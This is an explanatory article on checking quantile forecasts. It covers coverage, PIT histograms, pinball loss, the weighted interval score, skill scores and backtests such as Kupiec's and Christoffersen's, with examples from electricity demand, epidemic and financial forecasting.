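# Checking the calibration of quantile forecasts, and why accuracy differs between peaks and troughs

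## What does it mean for a forecast to be calibrated at a quantile?

A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome is predicted to stay at or below with a given probability, such as 90%. This probability is the quantile level, usually written τ (tau). Grid operators use quantile forecasts for electricity demand, banks use them for trading losses, and public health agencies collect them for epidemics, because a single best guess doesn't show how far off it may be. Quantile forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

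Suppose a utility publishes a 90% quantile forecast of the next day's peak demand every evening, and tonight's figure is 8,000 megawatts. The utility is forecasting a 90% chance that demand will stay at or below 8,000 megawatts. A day when demand goes above the forecast is called an exceedance. The forecast changes with the weather, but the intended exceedance rate is always 10%, so a year should have 36 or 37 exceedances. Coverage is the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile, and the nominal coverage here is 90%. If demand went above the forecast on 73 days out of 365, the observed coverage was 80% and the forecasts were too low overall.

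Forecasters can make the same count at any level. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) does so at eleven levels from 5% to 95%, plotting observed against nominal coverage for each forecasting method. Two quantiles also form a prediction interval. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile is a 90% interval, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An interval can have the right coverage even if both ends are in the wrong place. For example, 90% of outcomes may fall inside the interval while the other 10% all fall above it.

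Energy planners often label a quantile by the probability that the outcome will exceed it. For example, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) issues "probability of exceedance" (POE) forecasts of each season's maximum demand. Its 10% POE value is the 90% quantile, which AEMO (2020) describes as a level that demand should meet or exceed once in ten years.

### Why one outcome cannot refute a quantile

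AEMO's *2024 forecast accuracy report* (2024) records that summer maximum demand in Queensland exceeded the 10% POE forecast. Cope, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Review of forecast accuracy metrics for the Australian Energy Market Operator* that such an observation should be rare but is consistent with the forecast, which gave it a one-in-ten chance. The size of the miss doesn't show that the forecast was wrong either, because a 90% quantile alone doesn't specify how far above it the outcome may go. Nor does an outcome below the quantile show that the forecast was right, since a forecast set far too high would never be exceeded.

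A stated probability can be checked only against a frequency, which takes many observations to estimate. If summers are independent, a correct 90% quantile has a 65% chance of being exceeded at least once in ten summers. A quantile set too low, which demand exceeds one summer in five on average, still has an 11% chance of never being exceeded in that time. AEMO gets only one new summer maximum a year for each region, so its *Forecast Accuracy Report Methodology* (2024) gives little weight to statistical measures and relies mainly on a qualitative account of where the outcome fell and why. Monthly maxima would supply more data, but Cope and colleagues warn that they may mislead, because a heatwave can run from one month into the next and the months of a season share the same El Niño or La Niña conditions.

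The outcome may need adjusting before anyone can compare it with the forecast. On 10 February 2017, when New South Wales reached 43.7°C, the authorities had asked the public to use less power and some customers had cut their load. AEMO's forecasts describe demand without such measures, so it added an estimated 490 megawatts back to the recorded demand and reported that the adjusted figure exceeded the 10% POE forecast.

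### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts can have the right coverage over a long record and still be of little use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore distinguish calibration from sharpness. Calibration is the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, so assessing it requires both. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it can be measured from the forecasts alone.

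A standard example with two imaginary forecasters shows the difference. Each day a number μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In the utility's case, μ would represent everything that today's weather reveals about tomorrow's demand. An informed forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues N(0, 2) every day. The variance is 2 because μ varies from day to day with variance 1 and the outcomes vary around μ with variance 1.

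The informed forecaster's 90% quantile is μ + 1.28, which changes each day, while the climatological forecaster's is always 1.81. Outcomes exceed each quantile one day in ten, because the difference between the outcome and μ follows N(0, 1) and the outcomes of all days together follow N(0, 2). When Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days, the informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. Coverage therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecaster, but width favors the informed one, whose intervals were 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65.

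For a utility deciding tonight how many generators to keep ready tomorrow, only the informed forecast is of use, since the climatological one is the same before a heatwave as before a mild Sunday. (Somebody sizing a power station that will stand for forty years might be content with climatology, and meteorologists routinely use it as a benchmark.)

Gneiting and colleagues therefore set forecasters the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by stating a narrower interval. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on AI models trained in advance to predict from tables of data, notes that a calibrated forecast may be uninformative and that a sharp but uncalibrated one is not trustworthy. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) still uses this aim to compare the two kinds of model.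 In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) add the qualification that sharpness is to be maximised "on the basis of the available information set". For example, a forecaster with no access to μ cannot honestly do better than N(0, 2).

The aim has a weakness, which its proposers pointed out. They conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the true distribution, but whether this holds depends on how strictly calibration is defined. They constructed forecasts that were too narrow on volatile occasions and too wide on calm ones, in proportions that made coverage correct at every level. The variances of these forecasts summed to less than those of the true distributions, so choosing the sharpest calibrated forecast would have meant choosing the wrong forecasts over the true distributions.

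### Average and conditional calibration

Average calibration means that observed coverage equals nominal coverage across all forecasts. Conditional calibration means that the two are equal within groups of forecasts defined by something known in advance, such as the season or the predicted value. If a utility's quantile forecasts are too low all summer and too high all winter, they may be calibrated on average but are not calibrated conditional on season. For prediction intervals, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) treats average coverage as only a minimum requirement, because averaging can hide such biases.

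Whether a forecast is conditionally calibrated depends on how we group the days. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, group by the forecast itself, and both imaginary forecasters pass that test. The climatological forecaster always issues the same forecast, so there is only one group. She fails if we group the days by μ instead, because on days when μ is 2, outcomes exceed her 90% quantile 57% of the time.

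Papers use the term "quantile calibration" for different properties. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) uses it for the conditional property and labels the average one "unconditional". *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses the term without a qualifier for the average property.

When a hospital forecasts a count, such as the number of admissions, many outcomes may equal the predicted quantile exactly, and no whole number may have a coverage of exactly 90%. Gneiting and Resin's condition therefore requires the outcome to be at or below the quantile with probability at least τ, and strictly below it with probability at most τ. A 90% quantile with 94% coverage can be correct under this condition, provided that admissions fall strictly below it with probability at most 90%.

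### The probability integral transform

Forecasts with good coverage at the 90% level can still have poor coverage at other levels. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from each. An autoregression, which is a standard time-series method, had the best coverage of the three for its 90% intervals, which contained 90.4% of outcomes, but the worst for its 50% intervals, which contained 55.6%.

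The probability integral transform (PIT) lets us check all quantile levels at once. It is the probability F(y) that the forecaster assigned to values at or below the outcome y, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If demand lands exactly on the utility's 70% quantile, the PIT for that day is 0.7. If demand exceeds the 90% quantile, the PIT is above 0.9.

For a continuous quantity such as demand, the PIT is at or below τ exactly when the outcome is at or below the τ quantile. So if coverage is right at every level, a tenth of the PITs are at or below 0.1, two tenths are at or below 0.2, and so on. The PITs are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their histogram should be flat apart from chance variation. The histogram also shows interval coverage. If it has twenty bars, the middle eighteen count the outcomes that fell inside the 90% interval.

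The shape of a histogram that isn't flat can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, too many outcomes land in the middle and the histogram has a hump. If the forecasts are too high, too many outcomes land in the lower parts of the distributions and the histogram slopes down from left to right; forecasts that are too low give the opposite slope. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, drew these shapes from 100,000 simulated outcomes that followed N(0, 1). The table lists the correct forecast and three of their four faulty ones, with the shares that the normal distribution implies for the two ends. It omits the fourth faulty forecast, which combines several faults.

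| Forecast | Fault | Histogram | Outcomes below the 10% quantile | Outcomes above the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | none | flat | 10% | 10% |
| N(0.5, 1) | too high | slopes down | 22% | 4% |
| N(0, 0.75²) | too narrow | U-shaped | 17% | 17% |
| N(0, 2²) | too wide | humped | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting points and use a similar plot called the rank histogram. It shows where the observation ranks among the model runs, and its shapes are interpreted the same way.

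The histogram's shape only suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. A forecaster whose distributions have the right width but sit one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the other half also gets a U-shaped histogram, with about 20% of outcomes in each end tenth. Widening those forecasts would flatten the histogram but would not correct their centers.

A flat histogram is even weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) simulated 8,000 days of asset returns with calm and turbulent periods. They estimated the overall distribution from the first 4,000 days and used it as the forecast for every remaining day. The PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat. The fault appeared only when they looked at the PITs in time order and saw that extreme values clustered. Correct one-day-ahead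 forecasts produce PITs that are independent as well as uniform, and Diebold and colleagues recommended checking both.

### Origins

The PIT is older than its use on forecasts; Gneiting and colleagues trace it back at least to 1933. They credit Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, with proposing it as a check on forecasts, and with the principle that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts and outcomes. Diebold and colleagues made the PIT histogram popular among economists. They argued that two users may rightly disagree about which of two wrong distributions is better, because the same errors affect them differently. But no user could do better than with the true distribution, so it makes sense to check how far a forecast departs from it.

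Quantile forecasts also have a separate origin in regression. Ordinary regression estimates how the average outcome depends on variables such as temperature. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed how to estimate a chosen quantile in a similar way, by minimising what forecasters now call pinball loss, a penalty that weighs errors above and below the forecast differently. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recalls that their work began with an observation about coverage. If the model includes a constant term, the share of data points below the fitted line differs from the quantile level τ by at most the number of coefficients divided by the number of points. With a year of daily demand, five coefficients and τ at 0.9, between 324 and 328 days must fall below the line. This guarantee applies only to the days used to fit the model.

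## What does pinball loss measure?

Coverage depends on how often outcomes stay at or below a quantile forecast, but not on how far from it they fall. Pinball loss takes the distance into account. Bassett and Koenker minimised it to fit quantiles to past data, and forecasters also use it to score quantile forecasts once the outcomes are in. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

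- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is at or below the forecast.

Suppose the 90% quantile forecast is 100. The pinball loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the outcome is 120, and 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the outcome is 80. Forecasting too low is therefore penalized nine times as heavily as forecasting too high by the same amount. With equal penalties, the best forecast would be the median, and the heavier penalty for forecasting too low raises it to the 90% quantile.

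Pinball loss has the same unit as the outcome, such as megawatts, and lower is better. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) calls the average loss over many forecasts the quantile score. Pinball loss is also called check loss or quantile loss.

The weights depend on the direction of the error, not on whether the series is high or low. If a utility's 90% quantile forecast is 10,000 megawatts in a heatwave and demand reaches 10,020, the loss is 18, the same as when it forecasts 5,000 on a mild Sunday and demand reaches 5,020. If demand in the heatwave is 9,980 instead, the loss is only 2, even though demand may be close to a record. Scoring the 90% quantile instead of the median therefore doesn't give peaks more weight. Peaks may still dominate the average loss, but only if the errors there are larger.

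### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let F(q) be the probability that tomorrow's demand stays at or below q, and suppose the utility raises its forecast by a small amount from q. If demand turns out higher, which has probability 1 − F(q), the loss falls by τ for each megawatt of the increase. If demand turns out lower, which has probability F(q), the loss rises by 1 − τ per megawatt. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

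−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

This derivative is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest when q is the true quantile, where F(q) = τ. For example, if τ is 0.9 and demand has an 80% chance of being at or below the forecast, the derivative is −0.1. Raising the forecast by one megawatt would then reduce the expected loss by about 0.1.

A loss with this property is consistent for the quantile. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, defines this to mean that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true quantile, whatever the distribution. Forecasters who want a low loss should therefore report the quantile they believe in. Coverage gives no such incentive. A forecaster could achieve perfect coverage for her 90% quantile by announcing an absurdly high value on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the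 tenth, but her pinball loss would be very large.

Pinball loss is one of a family of consistent losses for a quantile, given in Ziegel's slides. Each loss in the family applies an increasing function, such as a logarithm, to both the forecast and the outcome before taking the difference.

### The quantile level as a cost ratio

Pinball loss can also represent a financial cost. In a textbook problem, a newsvendor decides each morning how many papers to stock. Each paper she is short costs her Cu in lost profit, and each paper left over costs her Co. Dividing both costs by Cu + Co gives the two weights of pinball loss with τ = Cu/(Cu + Co), so her expected cost is lowest if she stocks the τ quantile of demand. If she buys papers at $0.50 and sells them at $2, Cu is $1.50 and Co is $0.50, so she should stock the 75% quantile.

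Ben Bouallègue and colleagues derive the same result for a buyer of protection, such as a grid operator holding reserves. Each unit of protection costs C, and each unit of shortfall causes a loss of L. An unneeded unit wastes C, while a missing unit costs L − C because the operator saved C by not buying it. The best amount to buy is the quantile at level 1 − C/L, which is the 90% quantile if C is a tenth of L.

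For such users, average pinball loss is proportional to the money that perfect foresight would have saved, but only if costs rise in proportion to the size of the error. If a shortage of 200 megawatts costs more than twice as much as a shortage of 100, pinball loss understates the cost of the larger one.

### From pinball loss to the weighted interval score

The loss at one level doesn't depend on the rest of the forecast distribution. Two forecasters with the same 90% quantile get the same loss at that level, even if their medians are far apart. Forecasters therefore often combine the losses at several levels.

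For a prediction interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the lower end is the α/2 quantile and the upper end is the 1 − α/2 quantile. Adding the two pinball losses and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval).

For a central interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, adding the pinball losses at the two ends and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the interval. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For example, 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval from 60 to 100. An outcome of 80 gives a loss of 2 at each end, and 10 × 4 = 40, which is the interval's width. An outcome of 120 gives a loss of 6 at the lower end and 18 at the upper end, and 10 × 24 = 240, which is the width of 40 plus ten times the distance of 20.

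The weighted interval score (WIS) is the average pinball loss over the median and the ends of several intervals, doubled. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained the score for use with COVID-19 forecasts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research groups, asked each team for 23 quantiles: the median and the ends of eleven intervals. With K intervals, the score is

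WIS = (1/(K + ½)) × (½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all K intervals),

where m is the predicted median. If the forecaster in the example adds a median of 80 to her 80% interval and the outcome is 120, the three pinball losses are 6, 20 and 18. Their average is 14.7, so the WIS is 29.3. The doubling puts the score on the scale of the absolute error: for a forecast that consists only of a median, the WIS is simply the distance between the median and the outcome, here 40.

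As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = 2 × ∫₀¹ (pinball loss at level τ) dτ = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

F is now the forecaster's own cumulative distribution function, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise. The CRPS therefore measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a step at the outcome. Bracher and colleagues computed both scores for 26 models that forecast influenza in the 2016/17 season and found that the scores agreed almost perfectly when the WIS used 23 quantiles. The hub's quantile levels are slightly closer together in the tails, so its WIS gives the tails a little more weight than the CRPS does.

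Both scores depend on how far the forecast distribution lies from the outcome. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score is slightly better for the first forecast, because its wider distribution gives 190 more probability. The WIS, where lower is better, is 103.9 for the first and 87.8 for the second, because the second's quantiles are generally closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, since its 95% quantile was 128 beds and the first's was 118.

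### Width, underprediction and overprediction

The WIS is the sum of three parts, which come from the widths of the intervals, outcomes above them (underprediction) and outcomes below them (overprediction). The error of the median counts towards underprediction if the outcome is above the median and towards overprediction if it is below. In the example with an outcome of 120, width contributes 2.7 to the score of 29.3, underprediction contributes 26.7 and overprediction contributes nothing.

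The split helps explain why one model scores better than another. Bracher and colleagues applied it to one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA. KCDE had the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were similarly wide, so nearly all of the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for outcomes outside its intervals.

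A well-calibrated forecast can have unequal underprediction and overprediction parts, so Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, warn against treating a large underprediction part as proof that forecasts are too low. Suppose that outcomes follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and that the forecaster issues the correct 80% interval every time. Outcomes fall above and below the interval equally often, but those above fall much further away, so the average penalty for underprediction is almost nineteen times the penalty for overprediction.

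### Why a low loss does not prove calibration

Pinball loss rewards both calibration and sharpness, so a forecast can make up for a weakness in one with strength in the other. The table shows how much one can offset the other, using four imaginary forecasters. Two are from the previous section. The informed forecaster knows μ, the part of tomorrow's outcome that can be known today, and the climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record. The other two also know μ but set their 90% quantile too low.

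| Forecast of the 90% quantile | Observed coverage | Expected pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 1.28 (informed) | 90% | 0.176 |
| μ + 0.84 | 80% | 0.196 |
| μ + 0.52 | 70% | 0.243 |
| 1.81 every day (climatological) | 90% | 0.248 |

The informed forecaster has the lowest loss, as she should. But the forecaster whose 90% quantile covers only 70% of outcomes has a slightly lower loss than the climatological forecaster, whose coverage is exactly 90%.

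The same happens with real forecasts. KCDE had a better WIS than SARIMA even though its 80% intervals contained every outcome of the season, while SARIMA's contained 88%. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. A model that uses price movements within the day had the lowest average loss, 4.02. Historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of returns over the last 250 trading days, had the highest, 5.11. Yet a test of calibration conditional on the forecast itself rejected the model with the lowest loss (p = 0.003) and did not reject historical simulation (p = 0.32). Dimitriadis and Puke split the loss into miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcomes to see where such differences come from.

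### The dispute over pinball loss

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) argues that the loss balances calibration and sharpness arbitrarily, and that very flexible models can heavily favour sharpness. The paper proves that for any set of forecasts with perfect average calibration on a finite data set, there are other forecasts with a lower pinball loss and worse calibration.

Changing a single forecast can lower the total pinball loss while moving coverage away from its target. Suppose the 90% quantile forecast is 100 on each of ten days, and the outcome is 80 on nine days and 120 on one. Coverage is 90%, and the losses sum to 36. Suppose we then raise the forecast to 121 only on the day when the outcome is 120. The loss on that day falls from 18 to 0.1 and the sum falls to 18.1, but coverage rises to 100%.

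This move requires knowing which day will have the 120. A forecaster with that information should get a lower loss, but without it no forecaster can expect to beat the true quantile. The proposition therefore doesn't contradict the consistency of pinball loss, which concerns the expected loss before the outcome is known.

This is more worrying for training, because a neural network is fitted to the outcomes in its training data and can shift its forecasts towards them, much as in the proof. In a simulation by Chung and colleagues, a network trained on pinball loss became less well calibrated on new data while its loss on the same new data was still falling. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which training on a proper score may favor an informative but miscalibrated version of a model that cannot represent the true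 distribution.

Chung and colleagues proposed several alternatives. One is a loss with separate terms for coverage and interval width, and the user chooses the balance between them. Another, MAQR, estimates quantiles directly from the errors at similar data points and then fits a model to these estimates. MAQR had the best average calibration on seven of eight standard data sets. On the Energy data set, its coverage was off by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for a network trained on pinball loss. MAQR also had the best pinball loss on the test data, so ranking the finished forecasts by pinball loss agreed with the calibration results, even though pinball loss worked poorly for training the network.

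The alternative loss did worse than pinball loss in a later test. Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026), in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, trained models of hourly European electricity prices on each loss. With pinball loss, the CRPS was 16.9 and coverage was off by 10.7 percentage points on average. With Chung and colleagues' loss, the CRPS was 21.7 and coverage was off by 27.3 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the pinball version used a separate linear regression for each quantile and the other used a neural network. Lettner and colleagues still conclude that proper scores often fail to ensure calibration, and the average coverage error of 10.7 points with pinball loss supports this.

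Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object to using the loss as a measure of calibration. On blood glucose data, ARIMA, a standard statistical method, scored better on a scaled pinball loss than models whose coverage was closer to nominal. This is a good reason to report coverage separately, but not to rank forecasts by it, because the climatological forecaster would then tie with the informed one. Chung and colleagues themselves note that training for calibration alone may produce nothing better than the long-run quantiles.

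Bosse and colleagues recommend proper scores for ranking forecasters, and separate checks of calibration and sharpness to find what to improve. The sharper forecast in the table is also preferable in practice because a constant adjustment can correct it. If the forecaster with 80% coverage learns from her record to add 0.44 to every forecast, her forecasts will match the informed forecaster's. The climatological forecaster doesn't know μ, and no such adjustment would supply it. Dimitriadis and Puke see a similar danger in bank regulation, where tests based on calibration may reject the most accurate model and accept historical simulation, which responds slowly to an emerging crisis.

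But a user who has to act on tonight's forecast may have no past record to correct it with. If a quantile meant to cover 90% of outcomes covers only 80%, she will face twice as many shortages as planned, however well it ranks.

### Skill scores

An average loss of 18 megawatts may be excellent for a volatile series and poor for a steady one. A skill score therefore compares the loss with that of a benchmark:

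skill = 1 − (average loss of the forecast) / (average loss of the benchmark).

A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than the benchmark, and a negative skill means it is worse. A skill of 1 would require every forecast to equal its outcome. In the table, the informed forecaster has a skill of 29% relative to the climatological one. Nobody could expect to do better without knowing more than μ, so a skill far below 1 need not mean the forecast can be improved. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) applies this formula to electricity prices at several lead times.

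If the benchmark for solar power is a single quantile for the whole year, a forecaster can gain skill just by knowing that summer is brighter than winter. To avoid this, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues divided the sunlight that reaches the ground by the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, which removes most of the predictable cycle before scoring.

Missing forecasts also distort comparisons of average loss, because a team that skips the hardest weeks will have a lower average. Bosse and colleagues describe how epidemic forecasting hubs correct for this. For each pair of models, the hubs divide one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, and a value below 1 means it did better than average. Bosse and colleagues advise including only models that made at least half of the forecasts, so that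 every pair has some in common.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

One forecaster may have a lower average loss than another by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995, asks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For each day t, subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's to get a difference d. The test statistic is

DM = (average of d) / √(V/n),

where n is the number of days and V is the long-run variance of d, which is its ordinary variance plus twice its covariances with its own past values. If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

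Suppose the average difference over 365 days is 1 megawatt and the standard deviation of the differences is 8 megawatts. If the days are independent, DM is 2.39 and the difference is significant. But a heatwave may give one forecaster an advantage for several days in a row. If the correlation between differences one day apart is one third and decays geometrically as the gap grows, V doubles and DM falls to 1.69, which is not significant.

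Dimitriadis and Puke applied the test to their forecasts of the 1% quantile. The model using price movements within the day had an average loss of 4.02, significantly lower at the 1% level than the 5.11 for historical simulation. Its advantage over GARCH, a standard volatility model with an average loss of 4.09, was not significant at that level.

The test is harder to apply when forecasts cover many places, as in an epidemic. If a new variant makes a model's forecasts wrong in fifty states in the same week, the fifty errors are not independent evidence. Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension for this case, and that forecasts for several horizons raise similar problems. Bosse and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of all forecasts made on the same date before testing, which makes false findings of a difference less likely.

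## How do you test whether coverage is off by more than chance?

Demand should exceed a correct 95% quantile forecast on 5% of days, or an average of 12.5 days out of 250. Suppose demand exceeded a utility's forecast on 20 of the last 250 days, so observed coverage is 92%. Even a correct forecast produces 12 or 13 exceedances less than a quarter of the time, so the utility needs to know how far the count can differ from 12.5 by chance.

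If one-day-ahead forecasts are correct, each day has a 5% chance of an exceedance, whatever happened on the days before. The number of exceedances in n days then follows a binomial distribution with mean n(1 − τ) and standard deviation √(nτ(1 − τ)). For the utility, the standard deviation is 3.4 days, so 20 exceedances lie 2.18 standard deviations above the mean. Correct forecasts would produce 20 or more exceedances only 2.7% of the time. The standard error of the coverage itself is 1.4 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many days.

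### Kupiec's test

The standard test of average coverage comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Let x be the number of exceedances in n days, p = 1 − τ the intended exceedance rate and p̂ = x/n the observed one. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

The observed rate p̂ is the one that makes the record most likely. The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of how many times more likely the record is at p̂ than at p, so it is zero if the two rates are equal. If the forecast is correct and the record is long, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

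For the utility, 20 × ln(0.08/0.05) is 9.40 and 230 × ln(0.92/0.95) is −7.38. Twice their sum is 4.04, so the test narrowly rejects the forecasts at the 5% level (p = 0.044). It would not have rejected them with 7 to 19 exceedances, which is coverage between 92.4% and 97.2%.

The chi-squared approximation is poor when the expected number of exceedances is small. A correct 99% quantile has an 8.1% chance of no exceedances in 250 days. The formula then contains the logarithm of zero, and *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) calls the statistic undefined. The software company MathWorks uses the limit, −2n ln(1 − p), which is 5.03 here, so the test rejects the forecast. The test also rejects when there are seven or more exceedances, so in total it rejects a correct forecast 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Exact binomial probabilities avoid this problem.

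Bank regulators rely on a similar count. A bank reports its value-at-risk, the 99% quantile of its daily losses, which it should exceed on only 1% of days. According to Campbell, the rules multiply this figure by at least 3 to set the bank's capital. The multiplier rises above 3 when a bank has more than four exceedances in 250 days and reaches 4 when it has ten. A bank with a correct model still has an 11% chance of having more than four exceedances in that period.

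Neither Kupiec's statistic nor the regulators' count depends on the order of the exceedances. Campbell points out that four large losses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, yet only the eight losses would raise the multiplier.

### Exceedances that come in clusters

A forecaster who ignores changes in volatility can have the right coverage over a year even if it is wrong in any given week. For this reason, Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised testing only average coverage. His independence test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another exceedance.

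Suppose the utility's 20 exceedances are either scattered over the year or clustered in five four-day heatwaves, with none on the first or last of the 250 days. The 250 days form 249 pairs of consecutive days.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance, then exceedance | 2 | 15 |
| Exceedance, then none | 18 | 5 |
| None, then exceedance | 18 | 5 |
| None, then none | 211 | 224 |
| Kupiec statistic (critical value 3.84) | 4.04 | 4.04 |
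| Independence statistic (critical value 3.84) | 0.11 | 68.6 |
| Joint statistic (critical value 5.99) | 4.2 | 73 |

In the scattered record, the exceedance rate is 10% after an exceedance and 7.9% after a day without one. In the clustered record, the rates are 75% and 2.2%. The independence test compares how likely the record is with these two rates and with a single rate for all days. Its statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

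The clustered record shows that the utility adjusts too slowly. When it issues a forecast, it already knows whether demand exceeded the previous one, so it should have raised its forecasts after the first day of each heatwave.

Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage checks the exceedance rate and independence together by adding the two statistics. (The sums in the table leave out the first day because it has no day before it.) The scattered record fails Kupiec's test but passes this joint test, because the joint test has a higher critical value and the independence statistic adds almost nothing to the sum. Campbell reports a similar loss of power for a forecast whose exceedance rate is 5% overall but 20% after an exceedance. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this fault 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

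The independence test compares each day only with the day before, so it can't detect a tendency for exceedances to recur a week apart. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between exceedances instead. Campbell cites a case in which it detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the earlier test.

Regular cycles in the data can also make a test unsuitable. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures, whose volatility follows a regular daily pattern. They found Christoffersen's original approach inappropriate for such data and considered a modified version and a regression-based test.

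### Regressing exceedances on what was known in advance

Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, proposed a regression test that can use any information available when the forecaster issued the forecast. Each day's "hit" is 1 minus the intended exceedance rate if there was an exceedance, and the negative of that rate otherwise (0.95 and −0.05 for a 95% quantile). If the forecasts are correct, the hits average zero and nothing known in advance can predict them.

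Their dynamic quantile test regresses the hits on a chosen set of variables and tests whether all the coefficients, including the constant, are zero. If H is the column of hits and X the table of variables, the statistic is

DQ = H′X(X′X)⁻¹X′H / (τ(1 − τ)).

The test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as X has columns. Dimitriadis and Puke show that the earlier tests fit into the same framework. Kupiec's test corresponds to a regression on a constant alone, and Christoffersen's joint test corresponds to a regression on a constant and the previous day's hit.

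Adding a variable for the season or the predicted level lets this test check peaks separately. Suppose the utility marks the 50 days with the highest predicted demand and finds that 10 of its 20 exceedances fell on them. The exceedance rate is 20% on predicted peaks and exactly 5% on the other 200 days. In a regression on a constant and a peak indicator, the constant is 0 and the peak coefficient is 0.15, so all of the excess comes from the peaks.

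When the variables only divide the days into groups, DQ is the sum over groups of

(exceedances − expected exceedances)² / (days × τ(1 − τ)).

The peaks contribute 7.5²/(50 × 0.0475) = 23.7 to the test statistic, and the other days contribute nothing. The critical value for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, so the test rejects correct coverage by a wide margin, whereas Kupiec's test rejected it only narrowly.

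The utility could use the forecast temperature, the predicted quantile or an indicator for summer. Engle and Manganelli suggest indicators for calendar years to check whether each year had the right share of exceedances. The variables must be known in advance, because even a correct forecast would fail the test if we picked the peaks by how high demand turned out to be.

Including the predicted quantile in the test also catches a forecaster who gets perfect coverage by issuing only absurdly high and absurdly low values. Engle and Manganelli show that if she chooses the days for each at random, her exceedances are also independent, so tests that use only the record of exceedances can't detect her. But her forecast is enough to predict almost with certainty whether the outcome will exceed it.

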